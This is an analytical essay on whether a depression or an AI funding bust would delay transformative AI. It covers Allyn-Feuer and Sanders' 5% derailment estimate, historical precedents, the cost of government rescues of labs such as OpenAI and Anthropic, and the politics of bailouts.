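Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, gave a 95% chance that a severe depression would not derail AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. This was one of ten conditions whose probabilities they multiplied to estimate the chance of such AI by 2043. They wrote before AI companies had spent anything like today's amounts. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity.

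They reasoned that the United States has had about one depression in 200 years that slowed technology, so the risk is 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years. They assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline, which gives a 5% chance of derailment. If only one in ten caused that delay, the chance would be 1%.

The Great Depression is mixed evidence on how far a fall in funding would delay AI progress. US patent applications fell by over 40% and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, but people still invented a great deal in the 1930s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also suggest that even the mild recession of 1969 may have delayed interplanetary travel by decades, because it affected how Congress budgeted for projects after Apollo. Political support for space travel was already fading, though, so the recession may have contributed little to the delay.

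Their 5% is the chance that an economy-wide depression will delay AGI beyond 2042. It excludes shorter delays, such as a lab losing two years and succeeding in 2035. It also excludes collapses in AI funding while other industries do well. The chance of a noticeable delay is therefore likely to be much higher than 5%, though the chance of a depression delaying AGI beyond 2042 may well be as low as they thought.

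### Whether governments would replace the money

Governments may not replace the private funding lost in a bust, though many people expect them to because they fear losing the AI race. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes how a US bust could let Chinese AI become the standard across much of the world, which would give Washington a strong motive to act. It also suggests that the United States might respond with new export controls on advanced chips. Those would slow China and cost the government little, but they wouldn't restore American labs' funding.

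If AI companies spent only half of the $1.4 trillion that UBS forecasts for 2027, replacing the whole loss would cost the government $700 billion a year, or about 2% of US GDP, until private investors returned. By comparison, the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth $8.9 billion, and most of that money came from grants it had already promised. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* puts the Pentagon's investment in the mining company MP Materials at $400 million.

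Rescuing the leading labs would be much cheaper, and the US government could afford it. Covering half of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 and half of the computing payments that Anthropic owes within a year would cost about $60 billion, nearly seven times the Intel stake.

Congress can act quickly in a panic. In 2008 it authorised $700 billion to rescue banks about two weeks after the Treasury asked. But the government expected to recover most of that money, and banks could use it at once. Industrial policy usually takes longer. Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, in August 2022, and the Commerce Department didn't complete its first award until September 2024. Even a fast rescue would come too late for some companies if lawmakers waited for them to fail.

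Officials have mostly denied that a rescue will be necessary. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said other companies would replace any lab that failed. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed a "systemic" risk (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). Governments tend to say this before a crisis whether or not they intend a rescue, because promising one would encourage companies to take more risks.

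OpenAI has been less consistent. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that in late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government support and quickly retracted the idea. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that if the company's bets were wrong, "the market, not the government, will deal with it". Yet OpenAI had also asked the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity.

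OpenAI has since discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). The gift wouldn't provide new funding, because OpenAI would hand over the shares for a public wealth fund. But the stake might make a later rescue more likely, since the government would lose money if OpenAI failed. The plan may also need an act of Congress.

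Bailouts have opponents on both the left and the right. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft House resolution, led by Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, that would refuse extra public money to companies facing collapse because of AI. Horowitz opposes a rescue from the right and compares it with the bank bailouts that helped create the Tea Party movement. Either party would find it hard to vote to give $60 billion to some of the most valuable companies in the country, unless voters feared a wider crash or a Chinese lead more than they disliked a bailout.

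The government could help without such a vote. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that easier permits for energy projects and lighter financial rules amount to a hidden rescue. By November 2026 the Senate had passed the permitting bill, but the House had not. Faster permits could shorten construction and lower its cost, but investors still wouldn't pay for data centres they no longer wanted.
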